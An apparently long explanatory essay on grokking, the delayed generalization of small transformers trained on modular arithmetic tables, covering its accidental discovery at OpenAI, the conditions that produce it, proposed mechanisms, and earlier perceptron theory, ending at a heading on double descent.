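# The accidental discovery of grokking, and whether research on sudden AI capability jumps would have found it anyway

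## What is grokking, and how was it found?

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network, a program whose answers depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network answers correctly. Most networks either improve on their training examples and on new examples at roughly the same time, or improve on the new ones for a while and then get worse. A network that groks gets its training examples right early, keeps failing on new ones through a very long stretch of further training, and then starts to get those right as well.

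Researchers at OpenAI named the phenomenon. They presented it at a workshop in May 2021 and gave a full account in January 2022 in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The name comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which "grok" is a Martian word for understanding a thing so completely that one becomes part of it. According to the lead author, Alethea Power, and later press reports, the discovery happened by accident when somebody left a training run going for much longer than planned.

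Many researchers study sudden jumps in what AI systems can do, some because they worry that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. Whether they would have found grokking without the accident depends on what the accident contributed and what the OpenAI team already had in place.

### Filling in a table

The tasks in these experiments are simple enough to do by hand. Modular addition is addition on a clock face: on a twelve-hour clock, 11 plus 3 makes 2. Modulo 5, the clock has only the numbers 0 to 4, and the answer is whatever remains after dividing the ordinary sum by 5, so 3 plus 4 makes 2. The full table has 25 cells. In this copy 12 of them are missing:

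| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | ? | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | ? | 3 |

Anyone who knows the rule can fill the gaps. Power and colleagues compare the exercise to a Sudoku. The task is harder for the network than it looks here, because the network receives each of the five values as an arbitrary symbol with no size or order, as if somebody had swapped the digits for unrelated letters. It must work out how the symbols relate from the filled cells alone.

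The 13 filled cells are the training set. The 12 gaps are the validation set, which researchers use to measure generalization, the network's ability to answer correctly on examples it didn't train on. In a September 2022 talk, printed in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), Power compared the training set to classroom teaching and the validation set to pop quizzes. Unlike a student, a network learns nothing from the quiz, so researchers can give it the same one thousands of times during a run and still measure generalization.

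In each training step, the network answers a batch of training examples, and the software computes the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answers. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, which takes one step if all the examples fit in one batch and more if they do not.

A network can get all 13 filled cells right either by learning the rule or by storing 13 separate answers, like the child in Power's talk who knows that "six plus four" calls for "10" but has no idea how to add. A network that has only memorized the answers will do about as well as guessing on the empty cells, getting about one in five right. This is an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to others. The usual sign is that the training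 loss keeps falling while the validation loss stops falling and starts to rise.

Two standard defences against overfitting are early stopping and weight decay. Early stopping ends training once the validation score has failed to improve for a set period. It saves computing time and assumes that a network that has stopped improving on new examples has learned all it is going to learn. Weight decay shrinks the weights toward zero during training. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes it as giving training a second aim, so that the network has to put high probability on the correct answer and also keep its weights small. This favours solutions that need few large weights over solutions that rely on many.

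### The published curve

The paper's best-known result concerns division rather than addition. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y on a clock with 97 hours. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, one step past a full turn. Because y cannot be zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues used a random half of them for training and the rest for validation.

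Their network was a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is more than enough to memorize a few thousand answers. In a separate test, the team scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations so that no simple rule could fit them all, and the network still reached 100% accuracy on its training set.

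The epoch figures for the division run are rough estimates based on an assumed batch size of 512 equations, the usual size in the paper.

| Training steps | Epochs | Accuracy on the training half | Accuracy on the validation half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Fewer than about 100 | Close to perfect | About chance, roughly 1% |
| 100,000 | About 10,000 | Close to perfect | Very little improvement until here |
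| Close to 1,000,000 | Close to 100,000 | Close to perfect | Close to perfect |

So the network needed at least a hundred times as many steps to show the first real sign of generalization as it had needed to fit its training examples, and something like a thousand times as many to finish. (In the body of the paper Power and colleagues give the ratio as 1,000 for the first rise above chance. That agrees with their own figures only if the network had fitted its half of the table within about a hundred steps.)

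The evidence for the delay in this result is stronger than the evidence for its suddenness. The published plot has a logarithmic axis, on which the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 steps is as wide as the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Nearly all of the improvement on the validation half falls in that last stretch, which is nine tenths of the run, so the rise would look much more gradual on an ordinary axis. This is a reason to define grokking as generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data, and to check case by case whether the rise is sharp.

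Someone watching the run would have seen the validation loss rise from around step 100 until about step 100,000, while validation accuracy stayed near chance. Pearce and colleagues note that the standard loss penalizes confident wrong answers heavily, so the loss can rise without any change in accuracy if the network becomes more confident in its mistakes. To an experienced researcher, this would have looked like ordinary overfitting that was steadily getting worse. An early-stopping rule based on validation loss would have had to wait more than 100,000 steps without improvement for this run to reach its recovery, which is longer than anyone would set for a network that fitted its training data in under 1,000.

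The curve comes from a run set up as a demonstration, not from the accidental discovery. Power and colleagues normally stopped their runs at 100,000 steps. For this one they raised the limit to a million and switched weight decay off because, as they explain in an appendix, they wanted to emphasize how late generalization can begin. At the usual limit, the same run would have ended with almost no sign of generalization. The thousandfold delay therefore reflects settings chosen to lengthen it. When the network trains on more of the table, the gap narrows and the two accuracy curves rise more or less together.

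Lucky guessing cannot plausibly explain near-perfect accuracy on more than 4,000 unseen equations. The team also looked inside some of the networks that had generalized. For modular addition, they took the weights of the output layer, which hold one list of numbers for each symbol, and reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional plot. In some networks, the symbols formed an orderly arrangement in which repeatedly adding 8 traced a path from one symbol to the next. Power told the 2022 audience that the network had built a circle of numbers, in effect the clock face. The network had received no information about the order of the symbols, so it had to recover that order from the equations.

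### Training time and model size

People who test large AI models also report sudden jumps, usually as model size increases rather than as training continues. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. To look for one, researchers take a series of models of different sizes, test each after training, and plot the scores against size. Each point on that plot is a different network, whereas a plot of grokking shows the same network at successive training steps.

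A sudden jump in ability between model sizes does not imply a sudden jump during training, or vice versa. If only the largest of three networks can add when training ends, there is a jump across sizes, but that network may have learned addition gradually. If all three grok at different steps and finish at 100%, the plot of final score against size is flat and doesn't show the sudden improvements during training. A jump during training can also be mistaken for a jump across sizes. If larger networks grok sooner and every run ends at the same step, the smaller ones will look incapable when they only needed more training.

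People call both kinds of jump phase transitions, a term borrowed loosely from physics for any sharp change in behavior as some quantity changes gradually. The shared label makes it easy to forget which quantity was changing. In the grokking paper, Power and colleagues used the same small transformer in all their experiments. They found a jump over training time, which is not evidence for or against jumps between model sizes.

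### Two accounts of an accident

Power and colleagues present late generalization as one of several findings in a study of small tables. Their paper doesn't mention a forgotten run or suggest that anything went wrong. Two versions of the story of the forgotten run became public later.

Power gave the earlier version in a short talk at OpenAI's San Francisco office on 14 September 2022, according to a transcript from Girl Geek X, which organizes such events for women in technology. Networks learning arithmetic commonly memorized their examples and failed every test, Power said, until "we got lucky and by lucky I mean forgetful." A coworker, whom Power did not name, went on vacation and forgot to stop one such experiment. When he came back a week later, the network had learned the task.

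*How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, an April 2024 article in Quanta Magazine, gives this version and quotes the same remark. Unlike Power's telling, it also says that automatic testing revealed the unexpected accuracy to the rest of the team, which suggests that colleagues may have known before the vacation was over. The article does not give a source for this.

The other version appeared a month earlier, in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*. In this version, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of the paper's authors, wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models kept memorizing the examples without learning to add. Then they accidentally left some experiments running for days rather than hours, though the article doesn't mention a vacation. When they came back, the experiments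 had worked, and they brought in colleagues to study what had happened.

In both versions, a network memorized arithmetic but failed to generalize, training went on longer than anyone intended, and the network's eventual success surprised the people responsible. Most of the differences are easy to reconcile. Power's unnamed coworker could well be Burda or Edwards, and "a week" is consistent with "a number of days". The versions are harder to reconcile on whether one run or several went on too long, and whether the person who started the run was the first to notice. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, also says the team accidentally left a model to train for much longer, but it names nobody and adds no detail, so it does not settle either point.

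The core of the story is probably true, though the vacation detail rests only on Power's word. Power belonged to the team but was describing somebody else's run, more than a year later. The talk, titled "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again", was meant to encourage people without a background in AI to apply for jobs there, and a story about a network that succeeded because nobody stopped it fits that theme almost too well. MIT Technology Review doesn't quote Burda or Edwards directly about the episode. None of these accounts includes a log, a date or a number of steps, so the forgotten run can't be compared with the million-step curve in the paper. However, forgetting to stop an experiment is an unflattering thing to make up, and the two versions differ in the way that memories of one event tend to differ.

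### When it happened

The first public report of grokking came at the Math-AI workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. The workshop's *Schedule* (2021) gives the date as 7 May 2021, and its *Accepted Papers* lists the grokking paper as number 20. The workshop paper and the 2022 version have the same five authors, but the workshop's list puts Edwards first and Power second, while the 2022 version puts Power first.

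The researcher Daniel Selsam posted the plot in an online forum on machine learning and theorem proving before the workshop had opened, commenting that the picture said it all. A few hours later, Rute (2021), in *Math-AI@ICLR*, wondered how the result related to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again.

The forgotten run must have happened before the workshop. The call for papers, *MATH-AI workshop@ICLR* (Wu, 2021), set a submission deadline of 26 February 2021. Unless the authors submitted late or added the result during revision, the run took place by then, and probably some time earlier, since they also had to repeat the result and write it up. It may date back to 2020.

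The longer paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2022, and some later accounts date the finding to around then. Quanta Magazine says OpenAI reported the result that month, which was eight months after the workshop. MIT Technology Review, writing in March 2024, places the original experiments "two years ago", by which time the finding was at least a year old. Pearce and colleagues date the discovery to 2021, which fits the workshop record. The date matters for any claim that someone rediscovered grokking independently, because from May 2021 on, a researcher who saw a network generalize late could already have heard about grokking from the workshop or from somebody who had read its papers.

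### What was luck and what was not

If the story is right, the accident supplied one ingredient, which was training time. The team had the others already.

Burda and Edwards were asking a question that led toward grokking. According to MIT Technology Review, they wanted to know how many examples a model needs before it can add any two numbers. Answering that means training on smaller and smaller shares of the addition table until the model fails to generalize. Power and colleagues later found that late generalization was typical near that point, when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could still learn within the time allowed. A team that wanted the most accurate network would have trained on as much of the table as possible, and would have been much less likely to see a delay.

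They also had a way to notice the improvement. With a small table and an exact rule, the correct answer to every held-out equation is known, so a score of 100% is unambiguous. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples throughout a run is routine, as Power explained to the audience in 2022, but a team that stopped measuring once the network had plainly overfitted would have had no particular reason to test it again when the run finished. If Quanta Magazine is right that the testing was automatic, the software kept testing the network long after anybody expected its score to change.

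Power's coworker forgot to stop the run, which mattered only because the run had no stopping rule of its own, or at least none that took effect within a week. An early-stopping rule or a modest limit on steps would have ended it before he left. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who was not involved in the work, asked in MIT Technology Review whether anyone can ever be confident that a model has stopped learning, since perhaps it has just not trained for long enough. That doubt applies to every failed run, and no laboratory can continue them all indefinitely.

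An unexpected 100% is more often a bug than a discovery. Validation examples may have leaked into the training set, for instance, or the scoring code may be wrong. According to the Girl Geek X transcript, the researchers recreated the effect many times and wrote the experiment twice, as two independent implementations, which is a good way to rule out a mistake in one program. They also moved beyond addition, and the paper covers about a dozen operations, including subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations (applying one reordering of five objects after another). They ran each experiment at least three times from different random starting points. This deliberate work turned a strange result on one machine into something that other researchers could reproduce, and Power and colleagues point out that a single graphics processor is enough to do so.

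Luck played a part in the choice of task. On one of the polynomials, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its examples but never generalized within the usual limit of 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from. If the forgotten run had used that polynomial, the coworker might well have returned from vacation to a network that still failed on examples it hadn't seen, and stopped the run.

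## What must an experiment do to show grokking?

The choice of operation was one of several that could have hidden the effect. To grok, a network has to memorize its training examples quickly and learn the rule slowly, and the run has to last until it has learned the rule. Both speeds depend on the data, the size of the network and the settings of the optimizer, which is the procedure that uses the loss to change the weights.

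### A small table, and not much of it

The network has to go over the same examples thousands of times. With batches of 512, one pass (an epoch) through half of the modulo 97 division table, or 4,656 of its 9,312 equations, takes about 9 steps. Power and colleagues usually limited their experiments to 100,000 steps, which is about 11,000 epochs at that rate. Few teams could afford the computing time for that many passes over a large dataset.

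The training examples also have to stay the same throughout the experiment. Because arithmetic problems are easy to generate, a team could have drawn new ones at every step from a much larger range of numbers. Its network would then have had no fixed set to memorize, and so no gap between memorizing and generalizing. Power and colleagues point out that earlier work on algorithmic tasks mostly studied networks with unlimited data.

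The share of the table used for training has to fall in a fairly narrow range. The best measurements come from the task of composing reorderings of five objects. The set of these reorderings, called S5, has 120 members, so the full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of them, each percentage point removed (144 equations) increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. These increases compound, so removing five points multiplies the time by between 1.4⁵ and 1.5⁵, or about 5 to 8. A run that needed 20,000 steps with 30% of the table would need roughly 108,000 to 152,000 with 25%, and would not generalize within the usual limit. Across this range, the network still fit the training examples in 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

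With a lot of data, then, there is no delay to see, and with slightly too little the run ends before the network generalizes.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Understanding Grokking* why there should be a minimum share of training data. Their network represents each number as a point and answers by adding two points. Suppose it has trained on 6 + 8 = 14 but has never seen 5 + 9. If it has placed the points so that 5 and 9 add up to the same position as 6 and 8, it will answer 14 to both. Pairs of training equations with the same answer push the points towards such an arrangement, and with enough pairs only one arrangement is left, with the numbers evenly spaced along a line. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the team calculated that this should happen when the network trains on around 40% of the addition table. When they trained real networks, the change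 came at about the same share.

Using less data doesn't always delay generalization as much as it did on S5. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations of a simpler type of network on modular arithmetic and found that doubling the data made generalization about four times as fast. By that formula, going from 30% of a table to 25% would lengthen the wait by less than half. But the formula averages over a wide range of settings and accounts for only 73% of the variation, so it could easily miss a sharp rise in the wait near the minimum amount of data.

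The amount of data needed also depends on the operation. Symmetric operations such as addition, where swapping the inputs leaves the answer unchanged, tended to need less data than similar but asymmetric ones such as subtraction. The data did not have to be clean. When Power and colleagues scrambled some of the answers, up to 1,000 wrong ones made little difference to how well the network generalized.

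### Network size and optimizer settings

A network can be too small to grok. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of a modular division table. The smallest ones that could learn the task generalized with no delay, including some with enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Larger networks memorize faster, and a consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing.

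To time memorization alone, Song and Ye trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn. The time rose exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the data filled. By their formula, memorization takes about 37 epochs when the data fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. At their estimate of 0.785 bits per weight, the data in the grokking paper's division run would fill about a tenth of the network's capacity, which suggests memorization in roughly 330 steps. The comparison is crude because the two teams' networks and training settings differed, but the estimate fits the published curve, on which training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000.

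The table can also be too large. At modulo 197 and modulo 199, no network size that Song and Ye tried showed a delay consistently across all ten random starting points. Modulo 97 was a safe choice, and perhaps a lucky one.

Power and colleagues compared optimizer settings on S5. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other settings they tried, which included adding random noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Some networks generalized without weight decay, but they had to train on a large share of the table. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, had to lie within a range of about one order of magnitude.

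The choice of optimizer alone can determine whether grokking occurs. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found settings at which AdamW reliably produced grokking and plain gradient descent never did. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the loss, is commonly used to train transformers, and Power and colleagues used it for most of their experiments.

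The exceptions include the million-step demonstration, which shows that weight decay is not strictly necessary.

### Early stopping on the published curve

An early-stopping rule's patience is the number of epochs it allows without a new low in the validation loss. In the million-step demonstration, the validation loss began its long climb at around step 100, so a rule that checked it once per epoch would have ended training very early.

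| Patience | Training stops at about step |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 190 |
| 100 epochs | 1,000 |
| 1,000 epochs | 9,200 |
| 10,000 epochs | 91,000 |

Even a patience of 10,000 epochs would end training before the first real sign of generalization. A slightly longer patience might also fail, because the count restarts only when validation loss drops below its previous low, and at step 100,000 the loss has barely begun to fall. Early stopping also usually keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation loss. Here that would be the network from step 100, which had learned almost nothing about division and may not have finished memorizing its training examples.

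### What happens during the delay

The discoverers conjectured that grokking occurs because random noise in training moves the network towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In a preliminary test on S5, flatter networks tended to generalize better. Later researchers studied the network's internal workings.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113 after it has grokked. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay and with all the examples in one batch, so that each step was also an epoch. The network turns each input into an angle, as on a clock with 113 hours, and adds the two angles. It then compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the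 comparison is

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is largest when c is the right answer. The whole number k is a frequency. It sets how many times the clock hand goes round as the input counts from 0 to 113. With k = 1, neighbouring answers would get nearly identical scores. The network used five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

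When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly. The finding has held up. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every training method that led to grokking on modular addition produced the same algorithm, although the number of neurons involved varied widely.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for its beginnings earlier in the run. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's accuracy stays flat. The restricted loss measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies. The excluded loss measured how well it did on its training examples with those frequencies removed, which left mostly memorized answers. The run divided into three phases.

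| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | On new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | It stores the training answers and makes no use of the five frequencies | It fails |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on the five frequencies, even for examples it has memorized | It still fails |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the stored answers | It quickly becomes accurate |

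So the network was learning throughout the flat stretch. It had largely learned the rule before its accuracy on new examples rose, and the rise came when it lost its memorized answers.

These measures depend on knowing the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of the run. A team in OpenAI's position, which had never seen a network grok, could not have used such a measure to decide whether to keep training. It would have seen about 8,000 epochs without improvement, even with weight decay speeding up grokking.

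### Why training abandons a solution that works

By epoch 1,400 the network gets all its training examples right, so it isn't obvious why further training should replace what it has learned. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorizing is an inefficient way to get the right answers. They picture the network as containing two circuits, or working parts, one that stores answers and one that computes them.

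The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, usually by enlarging its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high confidence from small weights. The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quick to learn. The generalizing circuit develops slowly but is more efficient. Once it exists, training can lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening it and shrinking the memorizing circuit, which raises accuracy on new examples.

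Varma and colleagues built a toy simulation with two lookup tables in place of the circuits. When they made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, the simulated network never generalized. When both tables learned at the same speed, the network generalized without delay.

The better evidence comes from predictions about real networks. A memorizing circuit has to store something new for every extra example, whereas a rule needs nothing extra, however many examples it covers. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network that had already grokked should go back to memorizing if they trained it further on a small enough part of the table. It did, and its accuracy on the rest of the table collapsed. They called this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the dataset size at which it happened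 didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

They also expected that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy. This was harder to find. At least six of 200 runs, which used between 1,500 and 2,050 examples (12 to 16% of the table), settled at middling accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it, so ungrokking is the more convincing result.

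The argument relies on weight decay, but the published division curve came from a run without any. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that ordinary training has a weaker bias toward efficient solutions, which would also explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

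Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, concentrate on the weight norm, a single number for the overall size of all the weights. In their experiments, networks with a large norm could fit the training data easily but did badly on new data, while those with a moderate norm did well on both. A network that starts with large weights, or that enlarges them while memorizing, quickly finds a solution that fits the training examples. Weight decay then slowly brings the norm down. If w₀ is the norm at the start, w_c the norm at which the network generalizes and γ the rate of decay, the wait is about

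t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

so halving the weight decay doubles the wait.

The formula predicts proportions more reliably than the length of the delay. It assumes that after memorization the loss stops pushing on the weights, so only weight decay changes their norm. In the delay law paper, Truong and colleagues measured how far the norm falls during grokking on modular arithmetic, and their figures correspond to a factor of about 3 to 5. At the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone would shrink the norm that much in 1,000 to 1,700 steps, but their network took about 8,000 steps after memorizing before its test accuracy began to rise. Presumably the loss was still pushing the weights up for much of that time.

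*Omnigrok* also helps explain why so few people had seen grokking. Standard starting weights are small enough that most networks generalize promptly. To make a network grok on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. They needed similar changes for film reviews and molecules, and the delays were generally less dramatic than on arithmetic. Leaving an ordinary image classifier training over a vacation would probably not have revealed grokking. Networks trained on the small arithmetic tables grokked without these changes, and the team could nearly remove the delay by holding the weights at a small norm.

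### A delay that can be proved

These explanations rest on experiments with networks that are difficult to analyze exactly. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. The model multiplies each of an example's m features by a weight and adds the results. It trains with weight decay on n examples, where n is smaller than m.

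Because the model has more weights than training examples, the examples determine only some combinations of the weights, and training corrects these quickly. The other combinations don't affect the model's output on the training examples, so minimizing the loss doesn't change them. They start at random values, which make the model's predictions on new examples worse until weight decay shrinks them enough. Weight decay multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

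The theorem assumes that the true rule is itself a weighted sum of the same features, that the training answers contain no errors, and that no example's feature vector is longer than some limit b. The starting weights are random, with variance ν². There must be enough examples, m must exceed n by a sufficient margin, λ must be small, and η must be below 1/(λ + b²). Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is still at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the error on new data is no more than c, where c is at least as large as ε. Then, with high probability,

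t₁ ≤ n · ln(6b²‖θ₀‖² / ε) / (2ηκ)

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s) + ‖θ\*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ)

Here ‖θ₀‖ is the length of the vector of starting weights, and ‖θ\*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights. Both κ and s describe how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. κ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the table of training features, and s is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. The grokking time is t₂ − t₁. Weight decay, λ, appears only in the bound on t₂, so dividing λ by ten makes the bound on the time to generalize ten times as large and leaves the bound on the time to memorize unchanged. The error on new data eventually falls below ε.

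Xu and colleagues typically used 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01 in their experiments. For features drawn from a normal distribution, a more specific version of the bounds puts t₁ at no more than about 1,500 steps (using a large-sample approximation for κ) and t₂ at no less than about 12,000. With λ = 0.00001, t₂ would be at least 120,000.

A delay can therefore arise with no hidden layers and no competing circuits. But this cannot explain the delay in the division run, because with λ = 0 the leftover weights never shrink and the linear model never generalizes. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that a delay can occur without weight decay in a different simple model. Each example contains one weak but perfectly reliable feature among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits the training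 examples using the irrelevant features, then takes much longer to learn the reliable one, in a time inversely proportional to that feature's strength. In this model, too much weight decay keeps accuracy on new data from ever reaching the target.

### How the explanations have held up

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents circuit efficiency and the weight norm as leading explanations of grokking. Several other studies from 2026 tested these explanations more directly and found that both need qualification.

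Weight decay matters as much as Nanda and colleagues reported, at least for small transformers. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports 15 runs on addition modulo 113 with weight decay and 15 without. All the runs with weight decay grokked, after 11,400 to 21,900 steps, but none of the others did within 50,000. The runs without weight decay still reached about 25% accuracy on new examples, far above the chance level of roughly 1%, so some might have grokked with more time, as the division run in the grokking paper did.

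Grokking occurred most often at an intermediate amount of weight decay in the small transformers of *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), so more is not always better. Some networks hardly need weight decay. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a network with a single hidden layer using squared error, and it grokked at around step 12,700 with no weight decay and around step 13,400 with fairly strong weight decay. But in their transformers, cutting weight decay from 1.0 to 0.3 prevented grokking within 25,000 steps. Varma and colleagues' circuit efficiency account fits the transformers much better than the simpler network.

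The idea of a special weight norm has needed revision, because a network can grok without reaching any particular value. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that networks grokked at almost the same norm each time when the norm was free to change. When the team held it at other values throughout training, the networks still grokked, but earlier or later. Holding it 10% higher roughly doubled the time. The norm therefore controls how quickly a network groks, although this effect changed with layer normalization, a common component that rescales signals inside the network.

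The arrangement of the symbols can matter more than the norm. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) added a training signal that carried the true structure of the task. Networks trained with this signal generalized earliest in the study, even though it more than doubled the norm. None of the 15 runs with the same norms but no signal generalized, and a signal with the wrong structure did not speed up generalization. This supports the earlier argument about points on a line, that generalization depends on how the network arranges its symbols.

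Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether networks grok because their weights become simpler. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in a table of weights. It fell fastest about 900 steps after the network had reached 95% accuracy on new examples, so the simplification came too late to be the cause. Forcing the weights to be simple from the start didn't speed up grokking, and in one part of the network it prevented 15 of 20 runs from grokking. These results don't refute Varma and colleagues' efficiency explanation, which concerns the size of the weights, not their rank. They do count against the broader idea that pressure towards any kind of simplicity is enough to cause grokking.

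### Which conditions were hard to meet

Most of what the experiment needed was easy to obtain. A few lines of code generate the table, the hardware was modest, and AdamW with weight decay was a standard choice. The learning rate and network size had to be roughly right, but a team tuning its network in the ordinary way could have found suitable values without knowing about grokking.

Training on a small share of a small table was less common, but Burda and Edwards reportedly asked how many sums a model has to be trained on, and that question made such training likely. Anyone else who asked it would probably have met this condition too.

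The hardest requirement to meet was a long training budget, though it could be far shorter than a million steps. With weight decay and 30% of the table as training data, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied needed about ten times as many steps to generalize as to memorize. The transformers of Mehendale and Chopra had memorized their examples by step 250 and reached 95% accuracy on new ones between steps 6,500 and 21,000, which is 26 to 84 times as long. Under these conditions, a team that set a fixed limit of 100,000 steps and checked validation accuracy at the end would have found grokking without anyone forgetting to stop a run. Power and colleagues used that limit in their paper, but by then they knew that generalization could come late. Before the discovery, a team had good reason to stop much sooner.

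## Had others already seen it or come close?

Many people trained small networks in the thirty years before 2021, and some of their runs must have gone on longer than planned. If any of them saw a network generalize late, or came close to seeing it, the accident at OpenAI probably only made the discovery happen sooner; otherwise, the accident mattered more.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton called a discovery that several scientists make independently a multiple, and one made only once a singleton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the history of science records thousands of multiples, and cited a 1922 list of about 150. He thought a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. By 2021 the tools for finding grokking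 were ordinary, but it is much less clear how many people were looking at anything that would have led them to it.

Two years earlier, Merton (1961) had proposed in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that all discoveries are multiples in principle, so singletons are the cases that need explaining. John Hedley Brooke, in the London Review of Books, sums up the idea by calling singletons "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that somebody else would have made the discovery if it had not already been reported.

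Whether others would have made a discovery anyway is hard to test, because once a report is public, other researchers read it and can no longer make the discovery independently. The lack of a second discovery is therefore only weak evidence that no one else would have made it. The best test is a discovery that stays hidden. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, retells this example from Merton.

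Grokking was public from the May 2021 workshop on, so the best evidence comes from earlier work. For later work, it matters whether the researchers had read about it. Many near misses are also missing from the published record, because a researcher who stopped a training run a day too early had nothing to publish.

A true precursor to grokking would have to show the whole pattern, including test accuracy that starts at chance and a long delay before it rises. With a loose enough standard, it is easy to find precursors to anything.

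### A sudden jump in 1990

Physicists had a theory of abrupt generalization about thirty years before grokking was discovered. They studied the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the total is positive. In one version, every weight is either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights answers a set of random examples, and a "student" must find weights that give the same answers.

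With few examples, a great many settings of the weights fit, and a typical one only partly resembles the teacher. Each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of the remaining settings, so a student with 1,000 weights needs at least 1,000 examples to pin the teacher down. In 1990 Géza Györgyi and, in another paper, Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung calculated that the error on new examples drops abruptly from a substantial level to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight.

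This is a phase transition in the strict sense, because the theory specifies what changes and at what point. Like grokking, it ends in perfect generalization of an exact rule. It also resembles the threshold that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues calculated for their simplified network, which was a minimum share of the addition table.

But the jump happens as the number of examples increases, not as training continues. The model also allows no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Above the threshold, in a very large network, only the teacher's weights fit all the examples, so a student that has fitted its training data has already generalized. Someone who knew this theory well might have predicted that generalization on a small table would depend sharply on the amount of data, but would have had no reason to keep training a network that had already reached 100% accuracy on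 its training set.

### Double descent

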